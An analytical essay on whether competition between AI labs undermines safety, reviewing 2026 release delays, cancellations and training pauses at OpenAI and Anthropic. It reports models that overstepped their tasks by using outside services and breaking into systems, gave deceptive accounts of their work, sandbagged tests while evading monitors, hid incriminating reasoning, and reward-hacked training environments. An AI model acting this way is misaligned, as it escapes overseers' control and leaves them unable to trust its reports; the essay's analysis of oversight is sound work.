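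Frimpong's study can't establish that competition caused the problems, because it chose companies for their strong competition and documented controversies. Without a lab under little competitive pressure for comparison, we can't tell whether the same problems would have appeared anyway. Microsoft is an awkward case because Frimpong found less visible conflict there but still treats the company as evidence that mature oversight remains at risk. Strategic prioritisation also combines pressure from rivals with a company's own commercial goals, so the study can't separate the effect of a growth target from the effect of competition.

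Frimpong acknowledges that public documents don't reveal confidential discussions, and that another researcher might have interpreted the documents differently, since one person did all the coding. Public records can also understate reviewers' influence, because a reviewer who quietly persuades a manager to fix a model may leave no trace in them. A well-written policy can have the opposite effect by making a weak review look stronger than it is. Internal records of how often reviewers asked for a delay, and how often they got one, would be much more informative.

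### Would the companies slow down together?

OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's revision both imply that a lab would be more careful if its rivals were too. Proposals for shared limits test that claim, because they offer each company a way to slow down without falling behind.

On 30 November 2026, after Dario Amodei had called for slower, more cautious development, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. A lab would have to show it has adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather give up superintelligence altogether than lose human control.

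They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and improving to one in five lowers it to 5. The measure is attractive because a lab can calculate a single number for any model on the same sample of text.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily manipulate it. Kaplan also warned that a limit based on it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text,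 so a lab could stay within the limit and still build something dangerous. The objection has practical importance because OpenAI's agents had become more persistent after this kind of training.

Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead lists agreeing to pause development at set safety thresholds as one way labs could cooperate, but also identifies output restrictions as a concern under American competition law. Rivals who agree to hold back better products may look like a cartel, even if their purpose is safety. Anthropic asked for official guidance on this question in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated in a less ambitious way, testing each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

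If competition is the main thing preventing caution, the leading labs should want a limit that constrains them as well as their rivals, and should accept outside checks on compliance. If ambition inside the companies matters more, they should prefer distant limits, or argue indefinitely about how to measure them. The proposals are too recent to show which is happening, and announcing one takes little effort. Kaplan's objections may be correct, but a company that wanted to avoid a limit could make the same ones. Each lab also has a competitive interest in the details, because a limit that stops the leader gives the others time to catch up.

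A firmer test would come if an agreed limit conflicted with a target, for example by requiring OpenAI to postpone its automated researcher beyond March 2028. Anthropic has already written that if all its close rivals could show that their most capable models were safe, it would delay its own until it had matched them.

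## Releases and training runs delayed or cancelled for safety

AI companies have also slowed down without waiting for their rivals to agree. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic between them held back two models, cancelled a third and postponed two large training runs, each time giving safety as the reason. These decisions are evidence that growth targets don't always outweigh safety objections, though a delay is weaker evidence if the company lost little by it or also had a commercial reason for it.

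### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out after a few days of tests and expert assessments. A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

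OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about it. OpenAI's announcements don't name the person who made the decision.

OpenAI stopped this work without proof that Astra was dangerous, because it couldn't rule the danger out. By 1 September, further tests had convinced the company that Astra was at the Critical level. If it had waited for that result, it would have worked on the model for more than three weeks with weaker protection. By contrast, the testers who disliked the ChatGPT update HH had only a vague doubt to set against good results from users.

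OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The delay may have been shorter than that, since the company had never published a release date. Before the launch, it limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop the model in the middle of a task. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping hackers, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the systems around it 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

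These are large improvements, but they compare Astra with an older model, not with Astra as it was on 7 August, so they don't show how much the delay achieved. Astra was also worse than its predecessor in one important way. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI released it anyway, pointing out that most of this evidence came from tests where people had asked the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall.

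OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be careful, because a second break-in so soon after the first would have frightened customers and regulators. The delay doesn't seem to have weakened its competitive position, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Astra was marketed at its release for its leading cybersecurity ability.

### OpenAI's largest training run

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, on hold longer. Heath (2026) reports in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI was studying what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". On 18 August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before going ahead.

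OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later. It said it had put new safety and security requirements in place, but did not say what the smaller runs had found. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the evidence of alignment had become strong enough or whether OpenAI had decided that better security was sufficient.

OpenAI wrote that the new protections had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI expects revenue of roughly $36 billion a year, so even the higher figure is less than four hours of revenue. The monitoring is a more lasting expense, although Heath points out that its 20% overhead applies only to monitored work. If OpenAI monitored half of its internal work, the total cost of that work would rise by 10%.

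Work on customer products continued during the pause. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in. The model was a research prototype, so deactivating it did not cancel a launch.

### A cancelled model and a shelved feature

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to meet its safety standards. The company's annual developer conference was the next day, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained the problems to *The Wall Street Journal*. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) reports that the model didn't follow instructions closely enough, was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and, without asking permission, used outside services in ways that went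 beyond its task.

Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 did worse than the previous Astra on tests of whether it stayed within its authority and reported its actions honestly. OpenAI seems to have applied the standard that a new model should not behave worse than the one it replaces. After withdrawing HH in 2025, the company promised that bad behaviour could block a launch, and it clearly did so with GPT-6.1. It isn't clear who made the decision, since Jain could have explained it publicly without having the authority to make it.

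OpenAI's decision not to release a model in October as planned is the best evidence that a safety test can override a launch plan at the company. OpenAI had expected the model to do much more work without human help. In 2024, by contrast, its leaders kept the GPT-4o launch date and agreed only to substitute an earlier version if the tests went badly.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company still had new models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and two smaller GPT-6 models had come out the week before. Businesses are also unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then lies about it. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further research (Davis, 2026). OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, perhaps a month after customers would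 have received GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.2 did better on the two tests that GPT-6.1 failed, the safety process worked as it should.

In March 2026, OpenAI also shelved ChatGPT's adult mode, which it had previously postponed. The feature would have allowed erotic conversations and probably increased usage, since xAI's experience with Grok suggests that sexual content attracts users. The decision is therefore a more direct test of a usage goal than Astra is. But OpenAI had started testing advertisements in ChatGPT the month before, and many advertisers don't want to appear beside sexual material. Families of users who had died were also suing the company. Safety, advertising and legal risk all favoured dropping the feature, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

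### Anthropic's first Claude and Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, a year before it had a safety framework. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalls that the company's early strategy was to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had become a worldwide success, so it may have lost the chance to be first by waiting. However, it was then a small company with no product on sale and far smaller financial commitments. A lab that has since made large growth commitments might decide differently.

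Anthropic had much more to lose by April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, according to the blog gu-log (2026). In June, Anthropic released a version with stronger safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

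The restriction did not apply to Anthropic's own staff. In a risk report on the model, Anthropic wrote that it used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and for generating data. A company can therefore withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one, so withholding a release has a limited effect on any target for automating research.

Commercial considerations may also have favoured a limited release. Some outsiders guessed that the model was so large that Anthropic would struggle to serve it cheaply until it had newer chips. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release is also effective advertising, whatever the motive. Neither point shows that the danger was invented, but both suggest that Anthropic gave up less by restricting this model than it would have by restricting one that was cheap to run and ready to sell.

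A less publicised decision from the same month probably cost Anthropic more. Gizmodo reports that around 150 product engineers began moving to security, reliability and privacy work in early April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. New features bring in customers, so in this case Anthropic put security ahead of growth work.

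### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of Amodei's essay in which he wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, and he said no incident had prompted it.

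No rule in Anthropic's policy appears to have required it to delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model, since in February the company had withdrawn its general promise to pause. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Existing products were unaffected. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. If a generation of models took 90 days and no other work could fill the wait, that rule would lengthen it to 104 days.

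Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. But starting training late doesn't necessarily delay the finished model by as much, since engineers can use the time to prepare and may then train faster. Anthropic could also use some of the idle chips to serve customers. It had spent about $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter, so spare capacity would have been valuable.

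The timing fits the idea that a need for money discourages caution. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Anthropic's shares had started trading eleven days earlier, after its record share sale. The company could afford to wait, and the announcement could no longer lower the price of the offering. However, the need for money had not stopped Amodei from calling for a slowdown in September, or Anthropic from pausing some training during the summer while it was preparing to sell shares.

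In August, Heath had suggested that investors would react strongly if a listed company paused training as OpenAI had. Anthropic took that risk almost as soon as it was listed. Its founders held a voting majority, so disappointed shareholders could not easily remove them for it.

Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving, gives the company "a great deal of credit" for the delay and for moving researchers to safety work, but was disturbed by how strong the reasons had to be before the company would risk falling behind. The letter also mentions a recent safety policy that Anthropic dropped because of competition. The company had planned to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it stores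 none of a business customer's conversations, but reversed the plan.

### When safety objections succeed

A release or training run might be easier to stop if a threshold was set beforehand, someone has the power to stop it, testers can measure the problem, or an incident has drawn public attention. The table compares the delayed projects with three that went ahead despite warnings. "Objectors could stop it" means the people who were worried had the authority to act themselves.

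| Case | Threshold set beforehand | Objectors could stop it | Measured problem | Recent public incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delayed, restricted or cancelled** | | | | |
| First Claude, 2022 | No | Yes | None published | No |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None that required it | Not known | Yes | No |
| Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Not known | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not known | Not known | Yes | Yes |
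| Anthropic's pretraining run, November 2026 | None that required it | Yes | None published | Yes |
| **Went ahead** | | | | |
| ChatGPT update HH, April 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Grok image editing on X, December 2025 | Not known | No | Not known | No |
| OpenAI's hacking tests, June 2026 | No clear rule | Unclear | An alert | No |

A company can slow down without a threshold, since Astra is the only case where one is known to have triggered the slowdown. In that case, the threshold made OpenAI act quickly. The company announced the restrictions the day after it reached its conclusion, without having to debate whether Critical hacking ability was a good enough reason. A threshold can also leave gaps, as this one did when Astra became harder to monitor.

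Three of the five successful cases involved a measured problem, while in the failed cases the evidence was weaker or easier to explain away. HH's testers had an impression but no test result, and the alert during OpenAI's hacking tests was easy to mistake for normal activity. Companies' preference for measurable results usually favours growth, but it can favour safety when a dangerous ability can be scored. For the same reason, a company could still put user numbers ahead of a serious danger that has no good test.

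The importance of having someone who can stop a release is harder to judge, because the companies rarely reveal who objected and who agreed with the objection. When Anthropic delayed its pretraining run, its leaders themselves had doubts, whereas at X and in the case of HH, worried staff had to persuade someone who wanted to release the product. OpenAI didn't mention the board's safety committee in any of its announcements about Astra, so the episode doesn't show whether the committee could stop a model that OpenAI's leaders wanted to release.

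Public attention seems to have led to more pauses after July 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more concerned about safety while trying not to lose customers to a more capable rival. It quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who welcomed the pauses but hoped the labs would act "proactively" next time. However, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview months before the summer's incidents, and a public scandal at xAI brought only partial changes.

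These comparisons can only suggest which conditions matter, because there are so few cases and the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a company under public scrutiny is likely to run more tests and so find more measurable problems.

### Short delays and distant targets

Arguably, none of the 2026 delays threatened the companies' main goals. The two-week pause, the 27 days before Astra's release and the roughly two months of restrictions on Mythos Preview were all short. OpenAI still declared its research intern finished on time in September and kept its March 2028 date for the automated researcher. When OpenAI slowed Astra, four weeks was about 5% of the time left before that date, and a company can often make up such a loss by working faster later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies were slowing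 parts of their work but "neither is stopping".

The reply is that a safety process should delay a model for as long as it takes to fix the fault. If engineers can fix it in four weeks, waiting a year just to miss a target would make nobody safer. A short delay is worrying if the fault remains, so the sceptic needs to show that the repair was inadequate.

How a delay ends offers some evidence on this. If the company sets the length in advance, the model may go ahead whether or not the fault is fixed. If the delay ends only when staff meet particular criteria, it can last as long as the repair does. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for a round two weeks, then kept some work on hold because it didn't meet the company's new requirements. Amodei's "at least six weeks" allows a longer wait if the security isn't ready in January.

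By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which its models train, faster than its systems could check them. Some rewarded models for cheating. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month to let the checks catch up. It had staff repair them and required each repaired one to pass a new review. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

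The repair was incomplete, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests run by an outside organisation, and it suspects that the remaining flaws in training contributed. The spring security work had also largely not covered such tests. In response, the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed off until staff could review them or improve the monitoring.

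Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that these pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and stronger preventive controls. His criticism applies even if every recent pause was long enough, because a company that decides case by case whether to slow down can choose not to. The pressure to continue will be greatest when a delay would make the company miss an important target.

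### Delays that nobody announces

Outsiders know about the April freeze only because Anthropic described it on 31 August, after its models' break-ins had become public. Anthropic also said then that it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February. The model had been learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly, and had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. Anthropic removed the habit by going back to an earlier copy of the model. Three days is a small loss, but a working safety process should produce routine corrections like this one, and Anthropic did not disclose it for six months.

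Labs may have delayed or cancelled many more releases and training runs for safety than is publicly known. A lab that never announces a release date can postpone the release without anyone outside noticing. It may keep quiet to avoid worrying investors or revealing its schedule to rivals. Failed objections can also go unreported, since a manager who overrules a tester has little reason to publicise it unless something goes wrong. We therefore can't infer from the known cases how often safety objections succeed.

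Companies also leave some models unreleased for reasons other than safety. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use and had never intended to sell this one (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It did not claim to have withheld Model 2 for safety.
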